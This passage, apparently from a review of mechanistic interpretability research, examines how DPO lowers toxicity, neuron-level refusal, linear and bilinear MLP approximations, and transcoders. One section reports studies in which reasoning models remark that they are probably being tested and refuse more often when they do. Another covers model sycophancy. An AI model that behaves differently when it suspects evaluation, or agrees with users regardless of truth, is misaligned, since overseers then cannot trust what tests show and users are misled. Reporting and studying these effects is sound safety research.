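The first account shows that the toxic neurons became less active, but not how much of the drop in toxicity this explains. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, set out to measure that. Andrew Lee, who led the first study, is one of the co-authors. They used GPT-2 medium again and added three larger models with gated neurons: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. Their toxicity probes had accuracies from 91.0% to 96.1%. For each neuron, they calculated how much its contribution to the probe's reading changed:

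Δ = (m_pre v_pre − m_dpo v_dpo)·W/‖W‖

Here W is the probe vector, m is the neuron's average activation on the toxic prompts, and v is its write direction, with m and v each measured before and after DPO. Suppose W = (3, 4), so ‖W‖ = 5 and W/‖W‖ = (0.6, 0.8). A neuron's activation falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and its write direction changes from (1, 0.5) to (0.98, 0.5). Its contribution was 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.8 and is now 0.5 × (0.588 + 0.4) = 0.494, so Δ is 0.306. If the write direction had not changed, Δ would have been 0.3, so nearly all of the change comes from the activation. The same is true in the real models, where the write directions barely move.

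A positive Δ means that the neuron adds less to the toxicity reading than before. This can happen in four ways, depending on whether the write direction points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before training. With made-up numbers and fixed write directions:

| Group | v·W/‖W‖ | Activation before | Activation after | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic direction, positive activation | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
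| Toxic direction, negative activation | 1 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| Anti-toxic direction, positive activation | −1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Anti-toxic direction, negative activation | −1 | −0.10 | −0.04 | 0.06 |

The first account covers only the top row. To test the rest, Yang and colleagues took the original model and patched chosen neurons to their average activations after DPO. They then scored the model's continuations for toxicity. The scores give the share of DPO's reduction that each patch reproduces:

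| Neurons patched | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 256 with the highest cosine to the probe | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Toxic positive and anti-toxic negative | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
| All four groups | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

The neurons most aligned with toxicity therefore account for at most a quarter of the effect, even in the model the first study used. A stricter selection, only the neurons whose write directions promote recognisably toxic tokens, accounts for even less, 19.7% in GPT-2 medium and less than 2% in the other models.

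### How much the four groups explain

In the gated models, the four groups reduce to two. Gerstner and Schütze pointed out that reversing both the linear read direction and the write direction of a gated neuron does not change what it does. But this reversal turns a toxic neuron with positive activation into an anti-toxic one with negative activation. The group sizes are consistent with this. In Mistral-7B, these two groups make up 29.7% and 29.8% of the neurons with a positive Δ, and the other two make up 20.3% and 20.2%. The remaining distinction is between neurons that push towards toxicity less after preference training than before and neurons that push away from it more.

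The four groups do differ in GPT-2 medium, because it has no gates. About 87% of its neurons have a negative average activation, and anti-toxic neurons with negative activations make up 51% of those with a positive Δ. Patching the toxic neurons with positive activations reproduced 41% of DPO's effect, and also patching the anti-toxic neurons with negative activations raised this to 98%. GELU's small negative outputs therefore matter in this account too.

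The patching result for all four groups is weak evidence because the researchers chose neurons whose shifts reduced toxicity. Between 52% and 58% of neurons had a positive Δ, and the rest shifted the other way. Patching only the neurons with a positive Δ should reduce toxicity more than DPO does, as it did in two models. Patching the others made the original models more toxic, which confirms that the sign of Δ is related to the effect on toxicity. But patching every neuron at once would be a better test of whether these shifts together account for DPO's effect.

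Yang and colleagues also observe that toxic-aligned neurons in these groups became less active and anti-toxic ones more active. This follows from how the neurons were selected, because when a write direction points towards toxicity and hardly changes, Δ can be positive only if the activation falls. Random shifts would also give about half of all neurons a positive Δ and sort them into the same four groups. The measured shifts had almost no correlation with a neuron's alignment to the probe (0.004 at most), and Yang and colleagues describe them as largely random.

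A check on GPT-2 medium raises the same doubt. Yang and colleagues replaced the probe with three perpendicular directions, roughly for curse words, mild insults and sexual terms. They found that 74.7% of write directions were toxic-aligned on at least one and anti-toxic on another, which made it impossible to sort neurons into groups, so they kept the single probe. That figure is almost exactly the 75% one would expect if most write directions had nothing to do with toxicity, since three coin tosses give a mix of heads and tails 75% of the time. For a typical neuron, "toxic-aligned" may mean only that a dot product happened to be positive.

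It is also odd that the patch did so little damage. If its description is taken literally, the patch holds about half of the neurons at constant values, which should badly disrupt the model's predictions of ordinary text. Yet log perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse, stayed at 1.94 in Llama. Overlap with reference text fell slightly, from 0.225 to 0.207.

The best evidence for distributed shifts comes from an experiment that used nothing from the DPO-trained models. Yang and colleagues selected 55% of the original model's neurons by their alignment with the probe, then lowered the activations of the toxic-aligned neurons by 1% and raised those of the anti-toxic ones by 1%.

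| Toxicity score | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 1% edit, no training | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |

So tiny shifts in the neurons are enough to make the text much less toxic if they all reduce toxicity. That doesn't show that DPO works this way, since under DPO nearly half of the neurons shift in the direction that increases toxicity.

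### Where the accounts agree and conflict

In both accounts, DPO barely changes the weights, leaves the toxic write directions in place and spreads its effect over many neurons. The accounts differ on how these changes reduce toxicity. In the first, they move the residual stream away from the toxic neurons' read directions, and the text is non-toxic because those neurons stay inactive. In the second, many small changes together lower the toxicity reading, and the toxic neurons account for only a small part of the reduction. The patching results favour the second account, though less strongly in GPT-2 medium than in Llama or Gemma.

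However, the projection formula can't detect the route that Lee and colleagues described. Suppose an early neuron writes along δ and so keeps a later toxic neuron inactive. The early neuron's effect on toxicity may be large, but its Δ is zero if its write direction is perpendicular to the probe. Patching measures such indirect effects together with direct ones. Patching the four groups while holding the 256 toxic neurons at their original activations could separate the two. If toxicity still fell by as much, the reduction would not require the route through the toxic neurons.

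### Does the direction survive training?

The formula applies one probe, trained on the original model, to both versions. This is reliable only if preference training leaves the probe's direction roughly unchanged. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared directions before and after post-training for two other properties. For truthfulness, they trained probes on five sets of true and false statements and tested them on a sixth. On activations from the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the base model scored within four percentage points of one trained on the chat version, and sometimes scored higher.

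For refusal, by contrast, adding the chat model's own refusal direction to its activations made it refuse every harmless request in the test, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. A probe from the base model would therefore be a poor guide to how training changed refusal. Whether toxicity behaves like truthfulness in this respect needs to be checked.

Du and colleagues also studied neurons that affect a third property, confidence. "Entropy neurons" in the last layer can raise or lower a model's confidence without changing which token ranks first. These neurons were largely the same before and after training, so they don't explain why chat models differ in confidence. The study did not trace the truthfulness or refusal directions to neurons.

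### Refusal in a few dozen neurons

Weight transplants in *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) located refusal mainly in the MLP layers, especially layers 8 to 11, but could not show how those layers compute it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched for individual units involved in refusal in ten models that accept both images and text. They trained linear probes to distinguish harmful requests that the model refused from safe requests that it answered, and used the probes to narrow about a million units per model to around 2,000 candidates. They then patched the candidates one at a time and kept those whose effect on refusal clearly exceeded that of 300 control units. Because other units can compensate for a disabled one, they repeated the search twice with the confirmed units disabled.

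This left 48 to 130 units per model for text, 88 on average, and the tests confirmed that refusal depends heavily on them. The same search found 0 to 9 for harmful images. The count treats a neuron's gate and linear input as separate units and includes single coordinates of MLP and attention outputs, so not all the units are neurons in the usual sense.

Li and colleagues labelled examples by the model's behaviour so that the probe would not just learn to detect dangerous topics. But every refused example was harmful and every answered one was safe, so a probe that detected only the topic would do just as well. The patching step matters more here than the probe because it measures refusal directly.

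The toxicity and refusal results are hard to compare directly because Yang and colleagues asked what training had changed, while Li and colleagues asked what the trained model relies on. Refusal looks much more concentrated, but a small shift in many neurons could still have its effect through only a few dozen of them. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) combines the two questions. It selects candidate neurons by how much their activations differ between the aligned and unaligned models, then patches them to find the smallest set with a strong effect.

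### Neurons that serve two purposes

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of what write directions add to a probe. Reasoning models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested, and they refuse more often when they do. The researchers looked for the neurons whose activations differed most between these remarks and the rest of the reasoning. Such remarks appeared in 12.6% to 51.8% of responses, depending on the model and benchmark. Suppressing 5,000 of these neurons cut that share to 1.4% or less, while suppressing random neurons had little effect.

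They used a linear probe to check whether the model had only stopped mentioning tests. The probe, trained on separate texts about testing and deployment, distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.814. Its reading fell when they suppressed the neurons, even with the text held fixed. The evidence is less clear before the model has written anything. Suppressing 30,000 selected neurons at that point lowered the reading by 1.98, but suppressing random neurons in the same layers lowered it by 1.07, so over half of the drop may come from general disturbance.

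In QwQ-32B, suppressing the neurons also made refusals rarer, and the missing remarks explained only 4–10% of this. The write directions supplied a better explanation. Among the selected neurons, write directions with a component along refusal were unusually common. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment but left the MLP output unchanged along the refusal direction r, a unit vector. If suppressing the neurons changes the output by D, the corrected change is

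D′ = D − (D·r) r

The remarks stayed rare, and about half of the lost refusals returned. So the same neurons write information about evaluation and push towards refusal. A probe for evaluation awareness would not have revealed this. The other half of the loss is harder to explain. Some of it may lie along directions that a single vector misses, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses several refusal directions, one for each set of prompts.

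The study also compared three stages of training in the OLMo 3 models. Remarks about testing were about as common after DPO as before it, but rose substantially after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. So did the number of neurons that met the study's criterion. Unlike the toxicity studies, this comparison identifies neurons separately at each stage, so it doesn't depend on one direction persisting through training.

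### Training only the selected neurons

A probe can also choose which weights to train. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, tried this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. They used a probe to select about 3% of the "neurons" in two Gemma-2 models and fine-tuned only those. On three sets of questions, they measured how often the model preferred the sycophantic answer:

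| Questions about | Gemma-2-2B before | Gemma-2-2B after | Gemma-2-9B before | Gemma-2-9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language research | 91% | 50% | 99% | 83% |
| Philosophy | 90% | 50% | 99% | 61% |
| Politics | 50% | 80% | 74% | 86% |

Sycophancy fell on two sets and rose on the third. Each question offers two answers, so a score of 50% could also mean that the smaller model had started to choose at random.

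The selected units also seem to be coordinates of the residual stream rather than neurons. O'Brien and colleagues converted the probe's weights into a vector the size of the MLP's input, which has 2,304 entries in Gemma-2-2B, whereas each layer has 9,216 neurons. Each entry corresponds to one coordinate, and the procedure apparently trained all the weights that read from or write to the chosen coordinates. To find the neurons, they would have had to compare the probe with each neuron's read and write directions. Even then, MLP neurons may be the wrong place to look, since *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) used similar probes and settled on attention heads.

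## What linear and bilinear approximations of an MLP capture and miss

Comparing a probe with every neuron in a layer is slow and can yield a list of thousands of small contributions. Treating the whole MLP layer as a linear map is faster, because a single dot product then gives a feature's effect on the output. The map can come from the layer's slopes at one input or from a fit to many inputs. Either way, it leaves out the thresholds and peaks attributed to neurons in earlier sections. Some researchers have instead trained models with a simpler nonlinearity that they can analyse exactly.

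### The slope at one input

For a small change δ to the input x,

MLP(x + δ) ≈ MLP(x) + Jδ

The Jacobian J is the matrix of slopes at x. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. For a layer without gates,

J = Σ_i σ′(k_i·x + b_i) v_i k_iᵀ

where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. ReLU has a slope of 1 above zero and 0 below it, so only the active neurons contribute to J. In a ReLU layer the approximation is exact until δ pushes some neuron across its threshold.

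Suppose that a later component reads the layer's output along a direction n, which could be a probe vector or the read direction of a later neuron. Then

n·MLP(x + δ) ≈ n·MLP(x) + (Jᵀn)·δ

The vector Jᵀn is the direction in the layer's input that corresponds to n in its output. The dot product of Jᵀn with the output of an earlier attention head or MLP estimates how much that component contributed to the reading. Repeating this step traces the direction back through earlier layers.

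The peak built earlier from three ReLU neurons, which is 1 at z = 4 and zero at 3 and 5, shows how far such an estimate can be trusted:

| Starting z | Slope there | New z | Predicted output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | +1 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4.5 | −1 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Depending on the prompt, a researcher who measures the slope would conclude that the feature raises the output, lowers it or has no effect. Each conclusion is correct for small changes to the prompt it was drawn from. The slope therefore helps to show which inputs mattered on a given prompt, but it doesn't show where the thresholds lie or that the function has a peak.

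Even on a single prompt, a feature's contribution is easy to misread without the constant term. At z = 3.5 the three neurons together compute z − 3, and at z = 4.5 they compute 5 − z. The output is 0.5 both times, but the feature contributes 3.5 in the first case and −4.5 in the second, and the constants −3 and 5 make up the difference.

### Observable propagation

Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) turned this idea into a method called observable propagation. An observable is a weighted sum of the model's token scores, such as the score of "she" minus the score of "he". They carry it back through the matrix that produces the scores, then through attention heads with the attention weights held fixed, and through MLP layers using Jᵀ. This gives a direction in an early layer that should predict the observable. Finding it doesn't require the labelled examples needed to train a probe.

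The result depends on where Dunefsky and Cohan take the slope. If an MLP's output already strongly favours "she", it may be flat there, with a slope close to zero. They therefore take one input that favours "she" and one that favours "he", and look for a point on the line between them where the layer favours neither. This works well for a step, because that point lies on the ramp. A peak has two such points, with opposite slopes. If the observable is the peak's height minus 0.5, it crosses zero at z = 3.5 on the way from z = 2 to z = 4, where the slope is +1, and at z = 4.5 on the way from z = 6 to z = 4, where the slope is −1.

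They tested the method on GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open model with 24 layers. For the choice between "she" and "he", they ranked the attention heads by the length of the direction computed for each, then compared this ranking with the results of path patching, which changes only what one component passes to another. The three heads with the largest effects under path patching were all among the top four by length. The head with the longest direction did not have a large effect, perhaps because it rarely attends to the relevant token. This comparison provides little evidence about MLPs, however, because the directions for single heads don't pass through any MLPs.

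A second test did involve MLP layers. Its observable was the total score of "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary" minus that of "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor". Carrying this observable back to the token for a person's first name gave an occupation direction almost the same as the one from the pronoun observable, with a cosine similarity of 0.966. On 600 prompts made from three templates and 200 names, the reading along the occupation direction explained 88% of the variance in the observable.

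The same direction predicted the output less well when Dunefsky and Cohan changed the activations. The observable averaged −2.95 on prompts with male names and 5.01 on prompts with female names. They added enough of the direction to each male name's activation to match a female name's value along it. If the model were linear and used only this direction, this would have closed the gap of 7.96, but the observable rose by only 2.4. Adding the same amount again raised it by another 5.4, to 4.88. The two steps would have had equal effects in a linear model, so the response curves upwards between the two kinds of name. A direction can therefore predict the output well across real prompts but give a poor estimate of the effect of changing the activations along it.

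Also in 2024, researchers used slopes to study sparse autoencoder features in models with one or two layers of GELU neurons. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features, like the one used on Haiku, and each feature here depended on many neurons. The slopes suggested that a feature for an opening bracket and quotation mark in code also responded to a Hindi character, which the feature's strongest examples had not shown, and running the model confirmed it. For a feature that responds to the "'t" in "don't", the slopes suggested that attention hardly mattered, but replacing the attention output changed the feature's activation considerably. On inputs that strongly activated a feature, the slopes generally agreed with the results of interventions, but they were unreliable on other inputs. A direction computed this way therefore describes how a feature behaves once it is active better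 than it describes what activates it.

### What normalisation changes

The model normalises the stream before each layer reads it, so the direction has to pass back through this step as well. If normalisation simply divides x by its length, the slope of the reading n·x/‖x‖ is

(n − (n·x̂) x̂)/‖x‖, where x̂ = x/‖x‖

The bracketed term is n minus its component along x. Removing this component rotates n by 6° if the cosine between n and x is 0.1, and by 37° if it is 0.6. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to x, so the rotation is usually small.

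Dunefsky and Cohan prove that for a random n in d dimensions, the expected angle is less than 2 arccos √(1 − 1/(d − 1)). This bound includes the effect of subtracting the mean. For GPT-Neo-1.3B, which has 2,048 dimensions, it is about 2.5°. They measured angles of 2.1° to 3.8° for the directions they used in three tasks. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, so their bound is about half as large.

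In a large model, normalisation can usually be ignored when only the direction matters. It mattered a good deal in the small GELU models, which had 512 dimensions and where a single token could make up much of the residual stream. Including the slope of the normalisation improved the results for some features and worsened them for others.

After normalisation, the size of a feature's reading depends on the rest of the vector. Suppose x = (3, 4, 0) and the first coordinate holds the feature. The length is 5, so the normalised feature is 0.6. If an earlier layer adds 12 along the third coordinate, the length becomes 13 and the normalised feature drops to 0.23. A neuron with a threshold at 0.5 switches off, even though the first coordinate is still 3. Doubling the feature in the original vector raises its normalised value only to 0.83, because the length grows too. To locate a threshold, a researcher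 therefore has to use the normalised activations or check that the length hardly varies across the prompts.

### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer keeps the product in a gated layer and drops the SiLU:

y = Σ_i (g_i·x)(u_i·x) d_i

In matrix form the activations are (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry and the rows of W and V are the read directions g_i and u_i. Along an output direction n, the layer computes

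n·y = xᵀQx, where Q = ½ Σ_i (n·d_i)(g_i u_iᵀ + u_i g_iᵀ)

If the input is a sum of features, x = Σ_a z_a f_a, then

n·y = Σ_a Σ_b z_a z_b (f_aᵀ Q f_b)

This is an exact sum over pairs of features. The number f_aᵀQf_b measures how strongly features a and b interact, and it depends only on the weights and the two feature directions. A ReLU layer has no such fixed number, because the joint effect of a and b depends on which neurons are active, which in turn depends on every other feature in the input. Sharkey makes this point by writing any MLP as a linear map whose outputs are each multiplied by a factor. In a ReLU layer, each factor is 0 or 1, and finding it requires running the layer. In a bilinear layer, each factor is a linear function of the input.

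The formula also gives the exact error of the slope approximation, which is δᵀQδ.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, simplify Q further by splitting it into eigenvectors e_i, which are perpendicular unit vectors, with eigenvalues λ_i:

n·y = Σ_i λ_i (e_i·x)²

The output is now a weighted sum of squared readings, with no interactions between them. The simplest interaction is the product ab of two features along perpendicular directions. Its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and its eigenvectors point along a + b and a − b, so the formula becomes the identity used earlier to build products from squares, ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)².

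Pearce and colleagues found this pattern in a six-layer bilinear model trained on children's stories. In an example they chose for its clarity, an output feature in layer 4 responds to negations such as "not" and promotes positive words such as "good" and "safe". They call it the not-good feature. In the weights, input features for negation interact strongly with input features that promote negative words, and neither kind has much effect alone. Two eigenvalues stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, and they are nearly equal and opposite, as they would be for a product. Predictions from the two eigenvectors correlated with the feature's activation at 0.66 overall and 0.76 when the feature was active.

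Other features were also fairly simple. In this model and two larger ones, with 12 and 16 layers, most output features had a correlation above 0.75 with an approximation that used two eigenvectors. However, a correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variance unexplained. Pearce and colleagues also found these correlations on inputs where the feature was active. On other inputs the correlations were generally lower, so the approximation is less reliable for predicting when a feature becomes active.

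A better test of analysis from weights alone used a small image classifier with a known rule: it had to output "true" if an image of a digit resembled a particular "1" or its negative. From the weights, Pearce and colleagues recovered one dominant eigenvector that looked like the target. The image's projection onto this eigenvector is squared, so the target and its negative produce the same response. For language models, the analysis still depends on data, since the input and output features come from sparse autoencoders trained on the model's activations.

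The bilinear form that allows this exactness also limits what one layer can compute. With everything else held fixed, the layer's output is a quadratic function of any feature z. The curve 1 − (z − 4)² matches the ReLU peak at 3, 4 and 5 but falls to −3 at z = 6. A single bilinear layer can't produce a step that stays flat on both sides, although several layers in a row can approximate one over a limited range. A single layer can more easily compute products, and therefore AND and XOR.

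Bilinear layers have performed about as well as standard MLP layers in tests. In earlier results that Sharkey cites, at about 120 million parameters, they did at least as well as ReLU or GELU layers and slightly worse than SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues report that bilinear layers matched SwiGLU's loss for the same training time and had marginally higher loss for the same amount of data. Both sets of models were small, so it remains uncertain how bilinear layers would compare at the scale of current models. According to the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), gated layers are still the default in deployed models, and getting a bilinear layer means training from scratch.

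The survey also notes that no exact description of this kind exists for a layer that keeps its activation function. The layer's weight matrices can be stacked into a similar-looking array, but the array doesn't describe what the layer computes.

### How much nonlinearity trained models use

Fitting a linear map to many inputs gives a different approximation from using the slope at one input. For the ReLU peak, with z spread evenly from 2 to 6, the best straight line is flat at 0.25 and explains none of the variance. If trained MLPs mostly computed functions like this peak, replacing one with a linear map should make the model much worse.

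In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) tested replacing MLPs with linear maps in six models with 162 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each layer, Balogh fitted a linear map from the MLP's input to its output on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, replaced the MLP with the map, and recorded the rise in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The paper is a single-author preprint from March 2026, and its results don't fully support some of its conclusions.

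| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest layer to replace | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | +1.6% | +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | +0.4% | +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | +8.6% | +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | +3.1% | +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | +7.4% | +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | +1.9% | +513.2% |

In GPT-2 Large, a linear map can replace any single MLP with little loss in performance. In Pythia-2.8B, the same is true of the MLPs in the middle layers, but replacing the first MLP ruins the model's performance. Balogh writes that every model has middle layers where the replacement reduces performance by less than 4%, but this isn't true of the layers tested in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B. None of the models comes from the Llama or Mistral families, whose neurons are gated.

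If replacing an MLP with a linear map raises perplexity only slightly, the MLP may be nearly linear, or the model may hardly need it on this text. Comparing this increase with the increase from removing the MLP would distinguish these explanations. Perplexity also rises quickly when replacing several MLPs at once. Replacing 12 of GPT-2 Medium's 24 MLPs raised it by 246%, though some further training reduced the increase to 72%.

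The linear map also raised the loss much more on some tokens than on average. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the increase was only 0.003 on the median token but at least 0.45 on one token in twenty. With natural logarithms, an increase of 0.45 means the model gave the correct token 36% less probability. Tasks like line breaking depend on a small share of tokens, so a layer could be essential for them even if replacing it barely raises the average loss.

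Balogh then trained a gate, a logistic classifier that sends each token through either the linear map or the real MLP. In GPT-2 Medium, it sent 40% of tokens through the linear map on average, and applying it to one layer at a time typically raised perplexity by less than 1%. But sending a random 40% of tokens through the linear map would also raise perplexity by only about 0.6% to 1% in layers where replacing the MLP for every token raises it by 1.6% to 2.5%. The gate does help somewhat, as in layer 9, where perplexity fell by 0.1% with 35% of tokens on the linear path. However, its AUC for predicting which tokens need the MLP was only 0.54 to 0.61 (0.5 is chance).

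Whether a token was a function word, such as "the" or "of", had almost no correlation with how much using the linear map hurt performance in GPT-2 Medium (0.002 in layer 1 and 0.05 in layer 23). Together, 13 properties of the token explained at most 1.3% of the variance in that drop. The gate had at first seemed to separate function words from content words, because the correlation between its direction and function-word status ranged from 0.18 to 0.62 across layers.

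Balogh also listed 221 tokens for which the real MLP in layer 12 seemed necessary and checked them on other text. Of the 149 that appeared in other Wikipedia articles, only 47 still met the criterion, and for 40 the linear map did better than the MLP. In fiction, 22 out of 100 still met it. The performance gap between the linear map and the MLP on a token in the original text had a correlation of 0.04 with the gap in the new Wikipedia text and −0.06 with the gap in fiction.

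These results rule out a fixed list of tokens that can skip the MLP. They are weaker evidence for Balogh's broader claim that context, not the token, determines when a model needs nonlinearity. Some tokens on the list occurred only ten times, and the effect of skipping the MLP is so skewed that an average over ten occurrences is mostly noise. This noise would lower the correlations even if the token's identity mattered. In the last layer, a gate that used only the token's embedding had an AUC of 0.567, while one that used only what earlier layers had added had an AUC of 0.605. But a predictor based on the type of token reached 0.607. All of these predictors are weak, and the differences between them don't support a firm conclusion.

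Balogh's strongest claim is that some MLPs in GPT-2 Medium were "actively harmful", but replacing four middle MLPs with linear maps was a slight handicap compared with training the model unchanged. After the replacement, training the rest of the model on Wikipedia text brought perplexity on that kind of text 10.2% below the original model's, and 13.5% below with more training. The same amount of training without any replacement lowered it by 14.8%. Only a version that could mix the linear maps with the original MLPs did better, at 17.3%, and it still had its nonlinear neurons.

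## Neurons or learned sparse features as the units of explanation

A linear map can't reproduce an MLP layer's thresholds, and a bilinear layer has to be part of the model from the start. To analyze an existing layer with its thresholds intact, researchers can study its neurons or train a wider network to imitate the layer with fewer units active at once.

The main objection to using neurons as units is that many are polysemantic. Sparse autoencoders, such as the dictionary that revealed the character-count features in Haiku, find directions that are easier to interpret. But Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda pointed out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that such a direction tends to combine a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A researcher would have to follow an impractical number of neurons to work out how a feature before an MLP layer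 affects one after it.

Patching and slopes avoid this problem, but they describe only one input at a time. Suppose patching one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. That doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether it sometimes stays inactive when the Polish-surname feature is active.

### How a transcoder works

The solution that Dunefsky and colleagues explored was the transcoder, which Ge and colleagues also developed in 2024. It is an MLP with one very wide hidden layer. It takes the same input x as the original layer and learns to produce the same output:

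z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

y = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder W_enc takes the dot product of x with a read direction for each feature and adds a bias. After ReLU, most of the activations z are zero. The decoder W_dec multiplies each activation by that feature's write direction and adds up the results. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − y‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

The first term is the error in reproducing the layer's output. The second penalises feature activity, so a larger λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate reproduction. A sparse autoencoder has the same structure but learns to reproduce its own input, so it describes what the model represents rather than what the layer computes.

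Each transcoder feature is in effect a ReLU neuron. Suppose feature i has activation z_i and write direction d_i, and feature j in a later layer has read direction e_j. Apart from normalisation, feature i directly adds

z_i (d_i·e_j)

to the preactivation of feature j. Only z_i depends on the input. If d_i·e_j is 0.5, an activation of 4 adds 2 on any prompt. The dot products of e_j with the token embeddings show in the same way which tokens activate feature j directly. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which are mostly endings of Polish surnames.

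The neurons of an MLP without gates also have this property, because the dot product of one neuron's write direction with another's read direction is fixed too. The advantage of transcoders must therefore come from having fewer active units or units that are easier to interpret.

As a test, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what nine features in GPT-2 small respond to without looking at any of the input text. One feature received contributions from earlier features for semicolons, surnames, years and opening brackets. They guessed that it responds to semicolons in citations, and the examples that activated it most strongly, such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", confirmed the guess.

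### Attribution graphs

If the attention weights are held fixed, contributions from other token positions are linear too. A researcher can then trace the output on one prompt back to the features that contribute most to it, then to the features that contribute most to those, and so on. The result is an attribution graph, with active features as its nodes and their contributions as its edges. Anthropic's attribution graphs from 2025 use cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. Whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce enters the graph as error nodes, which have no interpretation.

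Dunefsky and colleagues applied their method to the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, with prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17". The most variable transcoder features in layer 10 responded to start years within a certain range and raised the scores of later years. A handful of features recovered most of the original model's performance, while reaching the same level with neurons took many more of them. However, they chose both the features and the neurons by how much their activations varied, and a neuron can vary a lot without affecting the answer. The features had this problem too, as adding the 24th made performance drop sharply because it raised the scores of all years about equally.

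### Copying the output without copying the steps

A transcoder is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output, so it may compute that output differently from the layer. Suppose features a and b nearly always occur together in the training text, and an MLP neuron reads b. A transcoder feature that reads a instead would make almost the same predictions, and the difference would show only on prompts that contain just one of the two.

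Even when a copy of an MLP layer has the same design as the original, accurate output is weak evidence that its neurons match the original's. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained gated MLPs to imitate a layer of Gemma 3 4B that has 10,240 neurons. A copy of the same width left 2.3% of the output's variance unexplained, but only 72.6% of the original neurons had a counterpart in it with similar weights. A copy with an eighth of the neurons left 15.2% unexplained and had counterparts for only 0.9% of the original neurons.

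### Small circuits of neurons

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a simple behaviour doesn't involve a huge number of neurons. This is evidence for neurons as units of explanation, because if they were poor units, even a simple behaviour would be expected to involve many more. The paper's comparison of neurons with sparse features differed from earlier ones in two ways.

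The first change was to use the activations of the MLP's hidden units. Earlier work had used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which have no special meaning because the residual stream has no preferred axes. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The second was a better estimate of each neuron's effect, called RelP. Like attribution patching, it multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by a gradient, but it computes the gradient as if each nonlinear step were a multiplication by a constant. For example, SiLU(z) equals z times a factor between 0 and 1, and RelP treats that factor as fixed. At z = −1.28 the slope of SiLU is zero, so an ordinary gradient would attribute none of the output of −0.28 to z. RelP multiplies z by the fixed factor, 0.22, which gives the correct −0.28. RelP also halves the gradient through products, so that the contributions of the two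 factors add up to the output. If a gated neuron multiplies 3 by 2, each factor is credited with half of the output of 6.

Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should score "have" above "has". They set all neurons outside the circuit to their average values and measured how much of the difference between the two verbs' scores remained. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and a circuit of about 200 reproduced the score difference almost perfectly. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features did no better at that size. The model has about 459,000 neurons, though the circuit sizes count one neuron at two token positions as two.

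The connections between neurons were much less sparse. Recovering over 80% of the effect took about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 most important neurons. The prompts also came from only four sentence templates.

The team then traced how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with large effects and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions written by another language model. These fell into six groups, for "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

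One neuron in layer 23 mattered on most of the 50 questions of this kind. Changing its activation alone could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital. This is good evidence that single neurons can matter for a reasoning step. However, the 23 neurons are a hand-picked minority, and their descriptions cover when they are active, not how their activation depends on the input. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

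### Transcoder features that match neurons

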